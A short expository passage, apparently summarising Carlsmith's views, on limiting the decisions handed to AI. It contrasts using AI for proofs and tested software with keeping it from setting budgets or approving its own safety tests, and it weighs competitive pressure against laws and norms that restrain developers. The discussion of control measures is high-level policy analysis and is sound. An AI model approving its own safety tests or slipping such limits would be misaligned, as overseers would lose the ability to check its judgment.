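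The damage also depends on how many decisions people hand over to AI. A company could use AI freely for proofs and well-tested software but keep it from setting budgets or approving its own safety tests. With such limits, a four-year gap might expose people to less bad judgment than a six-month gap without them, while leaving time for research. The limits would be hard to maintain if competitors that ignored them grew faster. Carlsmith thinks laws and shared norms will probably be important for restraining AI development, since the least cautious developers might otherwise push ahead too soon.
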